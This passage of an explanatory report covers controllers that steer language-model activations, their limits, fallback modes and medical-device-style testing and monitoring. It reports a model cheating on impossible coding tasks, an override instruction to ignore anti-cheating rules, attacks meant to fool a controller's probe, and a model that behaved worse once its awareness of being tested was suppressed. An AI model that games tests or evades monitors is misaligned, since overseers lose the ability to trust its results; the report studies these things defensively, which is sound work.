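The simplest limit is a cap on the length of the vector that the controller adds to the model's activations. This cap is easy to enforce, but two vectors of the same length can change the model's output by very different amounts, and so can the same vector in two different contexts.

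Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that in a simplified language model, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as steering gets stronger. Words related to the target concept peak at higher strengths than other words, which leaves a range of strengths where steering works and the output is still varied. The peaks move with the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. The proof unrealistically assumes that each context contains only one concept, but the researchers also checked their predictions on eleven language models.

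A limit on output change deals with this directly. To choose the next word, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose candidate i has probability pᵢ and an edit changes its score by δᵢ. The new probability is

qᵢ = pᵢ·exp(δᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ·exp(δⱼ)

The KL divergence of the steered output from the unsteered one is the average of log(qᵢ/pᵢ) under the new probabilities. Substituting the formula for qᵢ gives

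KL = E_q[δ] − log E_p[exp(δ)]

where E_q and E_p are averages under the new and old probabilities. For small changes, E_q[δ] is about E_p[δ] + Var(δ), and the logarithm is about E_p[δ] + ½Var(δ), where Var is the variance under the old probabilities. Subtracting one from the other leaves

KL ≈ ½Var(δ)

An edit that raises every score equally therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, however long the vector is. Changing the score of a very unlikely word also has little effect on them. The table applies the formula to a choice between two words.

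| Old probabilities | Change in scores | New probabilities | ½Var(δ) | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | +0.2 and −0.2 | 60% and 40% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 99% and 1% | +0.2 and −0.2 | 99.3% and 0.7% | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
| 99% and 1% | −5 and +5 | 0.4% and 99.6% | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The first two rows have the same change in scores, but the estimated divergence is 25 times higher when the model is undecided. In the last row, the edit is large enough to reverse the model's choice, and the formula gives only about a ninth of the true divergence. A developer can use the formula to plan small edits, but should measure the actual divergence for large ones.

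### Steering with a penalty on output change

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* uses this formula in a method called MISVO. The method adds a separate vector to the hidden state at each position in the reply, just before the model computes its word scores. For every prompt, the program generates a batch of replies, has an evaluator score them, and adjusts the vectors towards the replies that scored above average. A penalty proportional to the estimated KL divergence limits these adjustments. After several rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring reply from any round.

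The researchers compared several versions on 100 prompts from a dataset of Reddit questions, using a 1.2-billion-parameter model. AISP is an earlier method that searches for vectors by random sampling. Best-of-256 picks the best of 256 unsteered replies. Vector length and KL divergence are totals for the whole reply.

| Method | Reward | Vector length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
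| Same method, no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Same method, penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Same method, penalty on directly estimated KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | None | None |

MISVO's vectors were 28% shorter than those trained without a penalty, but their KL divergence was 71% lower. If only length mattered, and divergence grew with its square, the shorter vectors would have a divergence of about 83, not 47.5. MISVO's penalty therefore also moved the search towards directions that disturb the output less. The penalty on length kept divergence very low, but held the reward below what the program could get by choosing among unsteered replies. A weaker length penalty might have done better, so this comparison does not prove that limits on length are always worse.

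MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, though it tied with choosing among unsteered replies in one of the six. As with Cho and colleagues' refusal controller, the reported score came from the same evaluator that was used to guide the optimisation, so the gains do not show that people would prefer the replies.

The researchers stress that their approximation is local and holds only for small edits. They also measured the divergence on text the unsteered model had written. An edit early in a reply can lead the model to write text it would not otherwise have produced, and the same vectors may have a different effect on that text. This measurement cannot detect such a difference.

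### Why a small output change can still do harm

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, regardless of what the words mean. Moving two synonyms from 50% each to 60% and 40% gives a KL divergence of 0.02, but raising the chance of a harmful reply from 1% to 3% gives only about 0.013. A limit on KL divergence is therefore a poor safety limit by itself, because a harmful change can score lower than a harmless one.

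Even a fairly strict limit can allow a serious change. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it refuses a harmful request, and it refuses 99% of the time. A limit of 0.1, the threshold that Siu and colleagues used to discard disruptive settings, would let the chance of compliance rise from 1% to about 8%. A service that receives a million such requests could then give about 70,000 more harmful replies.

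The limit can also block an edit that the developer wants. If the model is 99% likely to comply with a harmful request, making it 99% likely to refuse requires a change of about 4.5, so a refusal controller limited to 0.1 could not make that change. Developers could set a strict limit for ordinary prompts and a looser one for prompts where the controller is supposed to act. But safety would then depend on the classifier that separates the two kinds of prompt, and jailbreaks can make it misclassify a prompt.

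Small changes can also add up. A divergence of 0.01 per token totals 5 over a 500-token reply, so developers should limit the total as well as the divergence per token. When an agent runs commands, one changed word can matter more than the rest of the reply, for example if it determines which folder the agent deletes.

The choice of layer to edit also matters. Like RE-Control, MISVO edits only the output of the last layer, so any side effects must appear in the text. An edit to a middle layer could barely change the next word but still affect the reply many words later through attention, so testing only the next word would miss the effect.

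### Activation capping

A developer can also limit the model's internal state instead of the size of the edit. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this with activation capping, a method they took from earlier work by Lu and colleagues. If v is a direction of length one and h is the activation, the program computes the reading v·h and replaces h with

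h − max(0, v·h − τ)·v

The threshold τ is the highest reading the cap allows. With τ = −8, a reading of −12 stays as it is, while the program subtracts 5v to bring a reading of −3 down to −8. Most activations can therefore pass unchanged. But the cap does not limit the size of the correction, so a reading far above τ produces a large edit.

Meek and colleagues used capping to stop the language model Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on programming tasks. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, whose creators corrupted the tests so that a model can pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognises a faulty test and returns the answer that test requires. The researchers compared the model's activations in passages where it cheated and passages where it declined to, and used the difference as v. They needed only 24 recorded attempts to build v.

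They then ran 30 impossible tasks twice under each condition, along with the original, solvable versions to check that the model could still program.

| Condition | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
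| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Written specification only | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Capping worked well, but it reduced cheating to 3% or less only at the stricter thresholds. With 60 runs per condition, 3% is two cheating runs and 2% is one, so the best results are too close to rank. Even if no runs out of 60 showed cheating, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

The researchers added a written specification, a list of principles against cheating, to the model's instructions. This worked as well as capping and took far less effort, but a user can weaken it with other instructions. When the researchers added an instruction to ignore any rule that prevented the tests from passing, most of the benefit disappeared. They see this as a reason to prefer steering, but they did not test a capped model with the same instruction, so it is unclear whether capping would have resisted it.

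Capping did not clearly beat ordinary steering either. Adding a fixed vector, which the researchers had optimised to make the model decline to cheat, eliminated cheating at three strengths. At the middle strength, the model solved 82% of the original tasks. Capping alters fewer activations, so it should plausibly have fewer side effects, but this depends on the direction. When the researchers capped along an optimised direction instead, the share of original tasks solved fell to between 63% and 70%.

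Steering along the direction for cheating also affected other behaviour. The direction partly reflected how close the model was to finishing its reasoning, so pushing away from cheating also pushed the model towards submitting its work. Steering towards cheating while the model wrote short stories made the characters lie more often. Steering away made them somewhat more honest, so a cap meant for programming could also slightly change the dialogue in fiction.

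A threshold that works for one kind of task may be wrong for another. Meek and colleagues also tried their methods on written requests unrelated to programming, where the activations had a different distribution. They used 91 examples to choose new thresholds and tested on the other 309. Without intervention, the model gamed 42% of these requests. The most effective capping setting lowered this to 18% but raised the share of broken replies from 4% to 8%. The researchers tested one model and used another language model to judge whether its replies were cheating. A developer who uses capping elsewhere will probably need to choose the direction and threshold again.

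### When a limit disrupts the controller

Adding a limit to a controller after training can make it work worse, because the controller learned what its edits do at full strength. If the limiter weakens some edits and leaves others alone, their combined effects will differ from those in training.

Cho and colleagues tested three rules for adjusting the strength of their Gemma controller, and each cut accuracy on school mathematics from 55.65% to about 41%. On HarmBench, the same kinds of adjustment lowered the refusal rate from 49.75% to between 41.8% and 45.0%, roughly the rate without steering.

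Adjusting the strength removed the controller's benefit in mathematics, but the loss may be smaller than it looks. The unsteered model also appears to have scored only about 41.3% in Cho and colleagues' tests of controllers on new tasks. If the runs with adjusted strength shared whatever setting caused that lower score, the adjustments did not make the model worse than it was without the controller.

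The three rules show why a developer should train the controller with its limits already in place, although the rules themselves were not safety limits. Meek and colleagues did this for one of their vectors, applying the cap during training exactly as they would later. A limit can also hide a fault. If a controller constantly reaches its cap, the developer should treat this as a warning, even though the cap may keep the output acceptable for a while.

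### When switching off is dangerous

Limits reduce the harm a faulty controller can do, but someone still has to decide what replaces it. Switching off a brain stimulator, for example, can be dangerous.

When stimulation stops, tremor comes back within minutes, and slowness and rigidity can return fully within an hour. Most patients get through this, but a few develop a withdrawal syndrome. The German guideline *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* (Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger, 2024) describes how, within hours or days, the patient becomes almost unable to move, develops a fever and may lose control of functions such as blood pressure. Increasing medication is often not enough, and restarting stimulation is the most effective treatment.

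The guideline cites a hospital that reviewed 434 patients with stimulators. Surgeons had to remove parts of the device from 15 of them because of infection, which left these patients without stimulation for two to three months. Twelve managed at home, although their movement became much worse. The other three needed intensive care, and two of them died.

Shorter interruptions seem less dangerous. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 patients, 28 of whom had a stimulator battery run out. Most of the 28 worsened only temporarily, but three needed intensive care. That is 11% of the patients who lost stimulation, though the paper reports it as 1.4% of all 210. Both reviews rest on three severe cases each, so the true risk is uncertain.

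Pötter-Nerger and colleagues list several apparent risk factors, including more than five years of stimulation, advanced disease, and an excellent response that allowed doctors to reduce medication. The patients who benefit most from the device may therefore be among those least able to do without it. The guideline recommends checking the battery every three to six months, restarting stimulation early, and using drugs during any unavoidable interruption.

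These cases involve the loss of all stimulation. If only the adaptive controller or its sensor fails, the device can return to continuous stimulation at a setting the clinician has already tested, so the patient loses the benefits of adaptation but keeps the treatment.

### Leaving a controller in the middle of a task

Switching off a controller brings back whatever problem it was suppressing, though it should not cause anything like withdrawal syndrome, because a language model does not become physically dependent on its controller. If Meek and colleagues' cap stopped working, their model would presumably return to cheating on about a quarter of the impossible tasks. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the developer added the controller. A model may be unsafe to use without a controller that prevents harmful replies, but losing one that only corrects the format of exam answers is an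 inconvenience.

Switching the controller off in the middle of a reply leaves some of its effects in place. The text already written remains, and when McKenzie and colleagues gave their unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered reply, it seldom explicitly started again. If the controller edited a middle layer, the stored attention data from later layers also still contains the effects of those edits. The developer can remove them by recomputing the stored data from the text with the controller off, but this does not change the text.

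Switching the controller off mid-task is safe only if the base model is acceptable for the task by itself, can handle text written under steering, and has no half-finished action that it could complete badly. Cho and colleagues and Meek and colleagues kept their interventions active throughout each run, so their results do not show what happens when an intervention ends halfway. The alternatives below are engineering proposals that developers would have to test.

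Ramping down, which means reducing the strength gradually over many tokens, avoids a sudden change but takes the model through every strength in between, and these can be worse than either end. Cao and colleagues' vector from insecure code did the most harm at a middle strength, so a ramp down from a high strength would pass through that peak. Ramping makes sense only if the developer has tested the intermediate strengths and found them safe. It also keeps a faulty controller active for longer than an abrupt stop would.

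Switching to a fixed setting is closest to what a brain stimulator can do. The developer prepares a mild steering vector, tests it thoroughly, and uses it whenever the controller or its probe fails. This keeps some protection without relying on the faulty part. The vector has to be mild because fixed steering acts even when it isn't needed, and at high strength it made Babu and colleagues' robot fail at most of its tasks. The developer should not keep applying the controller's last output, since that may be the faulty edit that triggered the fallback.

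Stopping the task is usually the best choice when the controller protects against serious harm and no tested fixed setting exists. Stopping a chat reply does little harm, because the system can discard the unfinished text and return an error message. It can also go back to the point before the fault and rewrite the reply from there in fallback mode. Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. An agent that has copied half of a database and deleted the original records should not stop there, and a robot arm holding a hot drink should not lose power. Such systems need planned stopping points, where the agent has finished or reversed its last action and a person can take over.

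The right fallback can therefore change during a task. If a controller that only improves a coding agent's style fails, the agent could switch it off at the next pause between steps. If the controller prevents cheating, the agent could finish its current command, block further changes to files and wait for a person. A written specification could remain in the agent's instructions throughout, as a second layer of protection that doesn't depend on the controller.

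## What tests and safeguards should come before deployment?

Dose limits and fallback modes help only if they respond to real faults, so developers have to test them along with the controller before release. Manufacturers of closed-loop medical devices already do this, following public documents. Developers can find good questions to ask about an activation controller in these documents, although nobody has shown that answering them makes a language model safer.

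### What medicine asks of a closed-loop device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that monitor a patient and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps and anaesthesia machines. Its recommendations are not binding.

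The FDA recommends listing three kinds of hazard. Patient hazards include differences between patients, changes in one patient over time, and treatment effects on anything besides the measured variable. Device hazards include noisy sensors, delays, cyberattacks and changes to parts from other suppliers. Hazards in use arise because clinicians may trust the automation too readily, lose track of the patient's condition, or forget how to do the job themselves.

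The advice on sensors covers controllers that rely on a proxy for the quantity they are meant to control. For example, a device that gives oxygen to newborn babies is meant to control the oxygen in their arterial blood, but it may have to rely on a pulse oximeter, which estimates that level from outside the body. The manufacturer should measure how well the estimate tracks the true value across the intended patients, and decide what the controller does when the signal is poor or missing. In fallback mode, a person should be able to take over safely, and the design should allow for that person's reaction time and training.

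The FDA also describes how a controller can hide a problem by keeping a measurement normal. If a patient needs more and more of a drug to maintain normal blood pressure, and the controller supplies it, the blood pressure alarm never sounds. Similarly, an activation controller that holds a harm probe at a normal reading could hide a base model's drift towards harmful replies. A developer should therefore track how much the controller intervenes as well as the probe's reading.

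The FDA refers manufacturers to an international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, for many of the details. That standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), has sections on disturbances, alarms, logging and validation, and it explicitly applies to neural networks. Its introduction says that classical ways of validating software "can be insufficient" for these controllers. The FDA's guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and says that implants may need further safeguards. The guidance therefore only partly covers a brain stimulator with a learned controller, the closest medical equivalent of an activation controller.

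The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI-enabled device, along with the tests each change must pass and the risks it brings. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA recommends testing on data that was not used to develop the algorithm, generally from different sites than the training data, and setting passing thresholds in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change. Each new version should also be compared with both the previous version and the original. Comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update is allowed to lower a model's refusal rate for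 harmful requests by half a percentage point, ten updates could each pass and together lower it by five points.

| Document | Current version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on closed-loop control | September 2023 | Final, but older than the quality-management rules that took effect in February 2026 |
| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices | August 2025 | Final, replacing the December 2024 version |
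| IEC 60601-1-10 | Edition 1.2, July 2020 | In force while a working group prepares a second edition, according to ISO's *IEC/AWI 60601-1-10* |

None of the three was written for generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

### A test plan for an activation controller

The plan should start with a list of hazards, ideally written before training, while the developer can still change the reward. The entries below adapt the FDA's categories.

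| Hazard | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts vary | A threshold set on English conversations is wrong for Korean ones | Report results separately by language, topic and length |
| The probe fails | A software fault freezes its reading | Feed in missing, frozen and extreme readings, and check that the fallback starts |
| The edit has side effects | A mathematics controller weakens refusals | Run a wide set of tests with the controller on and off |
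| Controllers interact | Two edits are safe separately but not together | Test every combination that can run at once |
| A component changes | A supplier updates the base model | Repeat the approval tests |
| People trust the system too much | Staff stop reading replies because the dashboard shows no alarms | Plant known faults and time the response |

The fallback needs its own tests. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* explains that closed-loop insulin systems return to a preset insulin rate when they fail, and that a badly chosen rate can leave the patient's blood sugar too high or too low for a long time. A fixed steering vector used as the fallback could also become unsuitable as the model or its users change.

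At least one evaluator should play no part in training the controller, for the reasons Cho and colleagues' refusal classifier illustrated. It should also play no part in choosing between finished controllers. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good controllers on a test with a standard error of one percentage point. The top scorer will appear almost two points better than average by luck alone. The developer should choose a controller with one test set and measure its performance on another.

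Tests of general ability alone can miss the largest side effects of steering. When Siu and colleagues averaged the side effects for each model, reasoning scores changed least, by less than 2%. The largest changes were in social behaviour and moral or political judgement, and exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. The test plan should therefore also cover honesty, flattery, bias, privacy and refusals, and include the jailbreak tests that Goyal and Daumé found necessary.

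Some test attacks should target the controller itself. An attacker might write text that makes the probe classify a harmful request as harmless, or that drives the controller to its maximum dose. Testers should know how the controller works, because real attackers may find out.

Long conversations need separate tests because a feedback loop can take many turns to go wrong. Engineers of medical controllers face a similar problem, and *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes how they vary the parameters of a physiological model to simulate a wide range of patients, then run the controller on each. A developer can likewise use another language model to simulate users who differ in language, patience and persistence. This test should be more realistic than the medical one because it runs the real base model and simulates only the users. It can still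 miss behaviour that the simulated users never show.

The plan should compare the controller with simpler alternatives as well as with the unsteered model:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| No steering | The controller's total effect |
| Random directions with the same effect on output | Whether its choice of direction matters |
| Its own edits, replayed at random times | Whether its timing matters |
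| A fixed vector | Whether a learned, responsive controller improves on a simple one |
| A plain prompt | Whether editing activations adds anything to a written instruction |

The replay test copies Little and colleagues' experiment, which used randomly timed brain stimulation. The comparison with a prompt takes little work and could show that the controller is unnecessary, since Meek and colleagues' written specification worked about as well as activation capping. If a prompt does as well as the controller even when users try to override it, the developer has little reason to accept the controller's risks.

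### Random on and off periods

A developer who compares scores from before and after adding a controller can credit it with a change that something else caused. Suppose an evaluator flags 2.0% of replies as harmful in the week before the controller's release and 1.5% in the week after. The rate might have fallen because users sent fewer dangerous requests in the second week. If it would have been 1.2% that week without the controller, then the controller increased harmful replies.

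Random assignment separates the two explanations. During the same week, the system randomly switches the controller on for some conversations and off for others, so both groups have a similar mix of users and requests and the same model version. In this example, the evaluator would flag about 1.5% of replies with the controller on and 1.2% with it off. With one reply per conversation, detecting that difference with 80% probability (at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 23,000 conversations in each group.

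Tests of a controller can borrow from blinded crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in random order without knowing which one is active. Oehrn and colleagues used this design for brain stimulation. For a language model, the people who rate the replies should not know which came from the steered model. Users can know that a trial is taking place without knowing when the controller is on.

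In a test that compares the controller on and off, it should normally stay in one state for a whole conversation, because steered text continues to influence the model after the controller stops. A new conversation removes that influence, but earlier replies may still affect the user. Someone who has received a week of flattering replies, for example, may ask different questions the next week. To study effects like this, a developer would have to keep the controller on or off for longer periods for each user and leave a gap between them.

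In a separate trial, developers can switch the controller off at random points in conversations and compare the model's later behavior with its behavior in conversations where the controller was never on. Any difference is an after-effect of steering. The trial also tests whether the fallback works partway through a task.

Developers can also replay the same recorded prompts with the controller on and off, so that chance differences between prompts don't affect the comparison. But a recorded user cannot react to a changed reply, so replay works best for single replies. If the controller prevents serious harm, developers should use replay or simulated users when testing with the controller off, to avoid exposing real users to that harm.

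When a failure occurs in a test group assigned to use a controller, the assignment alone doesn't show whether the controller was running. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports a randomised crossover trial in adults with diabetes who needed dialysis. One patient had severe low blood sugar during the closed-loop period, but the system had been off for the previous 24 hours. A table of events by period would make the controller look responsible. The developer should compare the groups as assigned, to keep the benefit of randomisation, and use logs to check what the controller was doing at the time of each failure.

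### How many clean trials are enough?

A test with no failures can still leave room for many failures in use. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). For large n, this rate is about 3/n.

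| Trials with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures in ten million answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure cannot establish that. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Concentrating on risky requests makes testing more efficient. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the developer runs all 3,000 trials on harmful requests. If the trials produce no failures, the failure rate on harmful requests could still be as high as 0.1%. Ten million requests would include 10,000 harmful ones, so the limit would be about 10 failures, compared with 10,000 if the same rate applied to all requests. This limit doesn't cover failures on ordinary requests, which need their own trials.

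The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests provide much less information than 3,000 different requests. Attackers break this assumption because they search for the rare prompt that works and then reuse it. For attacks, a better measure is the time and skill a tester needs to find the first failure.

### Safeguards while the controller runs

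Since no practical test can rule out rare failures, some safeguards have to continue after release.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence for activation controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of every edit | Faults that nobody can reconstruct | Storage and loss of privacy | Moderate: Cho and colleagues logged every edit, but feature labels often misled |
| Separate monitor | High reward for bad replies | Computation and false alarms | Moderate: independent judges exposed over-optimisation in laboratory tests |
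| Alarm on unusual dose | Failed probes, runaway loops and hidden drift | Staff time | Weak: based on medical practice |
| Staged release | Rare failures that tests missed | Delay | Weak: the arithmetic is sound, but no controller trial has tested it |
| Frozen controller | New reward gaming after approval | Slower adaptation to new uses | Indirect: further training on a flawed reward can make behaviour worse |
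| Re-approval after a base model change | Edits that act differently in the new model | Repeated testing | Fairly strong: Cao and colleagues' recipe had very different effects in different models |

A log's size depends on the controller. Cho and colleagues' controller picks one feature per token, so four bytes per token are enough to record the feature and its strength. Ten million answers of 500 tokens each would need about 20 gigabytes. For the same answers, saving Gemma's full activation vector of 2,304 two-byte numbers at every token would take about 23 terabytes. A developer could log all the edits and save full vectors for a small random sample. The log should also record probe readings, software versions and every switch to fallback mode. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, argue that full technical detail can overwhelm clinicians.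 The people on duty therefore probably need a short summary, with the complete log available to investigators.

The monitor should share as little as possible with the controller. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* recommends a second "safety processor", preferably from a different manufacturer, that checks the main one and can stop the insulin pumps. Processors from different manufacturers are less likely to have the same fault. For a language model, the monitor could be a classifier that is trained on different data from the controller, reads the finished text, and is never used to reward the controller.

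Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose ten million answers include 1,000 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The developer has to pay people to review the flagged answers or use a second automatic check.

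A dose alarm should respond to patterns as well as to single large edits. The FDA gives the example of a device that stays at its maximum delivery rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. The alarm should also respond to an unusually low dose, since a safety controller whose probe has failed may do nothing. A gradual rise over several weeks could mean that the base model or its users have changed. None of these alarms would catch a controller that exploits flaws in its reward at a normal dose.

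A staged release limits how many people are exposed to a failure before it is found. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a full release that produces ten million answers would include about 1,000 dangerous ones, while a release to 1% of that traffic would include about 10. This helps only if someone recognises those 10 answers before the next stage, so the developer should make each stage long enough to review them.

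A frozen controller stops learning at release. A controller that kept training on users' ratings could pass every test and then learn to flatter them. The FDA does not forbid medical devices that update themselves, but it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates. A developer who freezes the controller can still collect data from the running system, train a new controller separately, and approve it under a plan written in advance.

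The plan should broadly define what counts as a change to the base model. New weights require new tests, but a different system prompt can also alter the loop, as McKenzie and colleagues showed in their experiments on resistance to steering. Compressing the model can alter the loop too, because it slightly changes the activations. The developer can run a short set of tests after minor changes and repeat the full approval if any result falls outside its preset range.

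### What laboratories have disclosed

One of the clearest public examples of steering by a major laboratory is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic let the public talk to for a day in May 2024. Anthropic had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The intervention was fixed, and anyone could notice its effect.

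Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed internal representations related to that recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse. In some cases it did, which suggests that ordinary test scores were somewhat too favourable. Such results need a comparison with random steering, because even random edits can weaken a model's refusals.

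Google DeepMind reported in early 2026 that it had used probes to detect misuse in public versions of its Gemini model. The probes monitored the model but did not steer it. The researchers found that probes often became less reliable when applied to long texts instead of short ones, which directly supports testing controllers on long conversations.

None of these disclosures describes a controller trained on reward and running in a commercial product. The disclosures also cannot show how common steering is, since a company can steer a model without telling its users. A developer who deploys a controller could at least publish what it changes, the reward it was trained on, and how the model behaves without it.

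### Is this too much for software that can be switched off?

Medical approval can take years, and an activation controller is much easier to remove than an implant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules for medical AI could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

Delaying deployment can also make people less safe. Suppose a controller would cut harmful replies from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 on a service that gives ten million replies a day. Each day of testing before deployment would then allow 5,000 harmful replies that the controller could have prevented. A developer should consider this harm when deciding how long to test.

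However, switching a controller off limits harm only after someone notices the failure. If a faulty controller caused one harmful reply in 1,000 on the same service and went unnoticed for a week, users would receive 70,000 harmful replies. Switching it off would not undo the effects of medical advice that people had followed or restore files that an agent had deleted.

Most of the test plan also takes far less time than a clinical trial, because a developer can run thousands of automated conversations in parallel and reset the model after each one. Human ratings, testing by skilled attackers and staged release take longer, but the developer can reserve the most expensive work for the controllers that need it. Medical regulators already reduce repeated work by authorising planned changes in advance.

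The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's proposal to consider how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. The same two factors can determine how much testing activation controllers need. A controller that adjusts a chatbot's tone could go through automated comparisons and a small staged release. One that steers an agent with access to files, or provides the main protection against dangerous replies, should go through the whole plan, with outside testers who have no stake in the release date.
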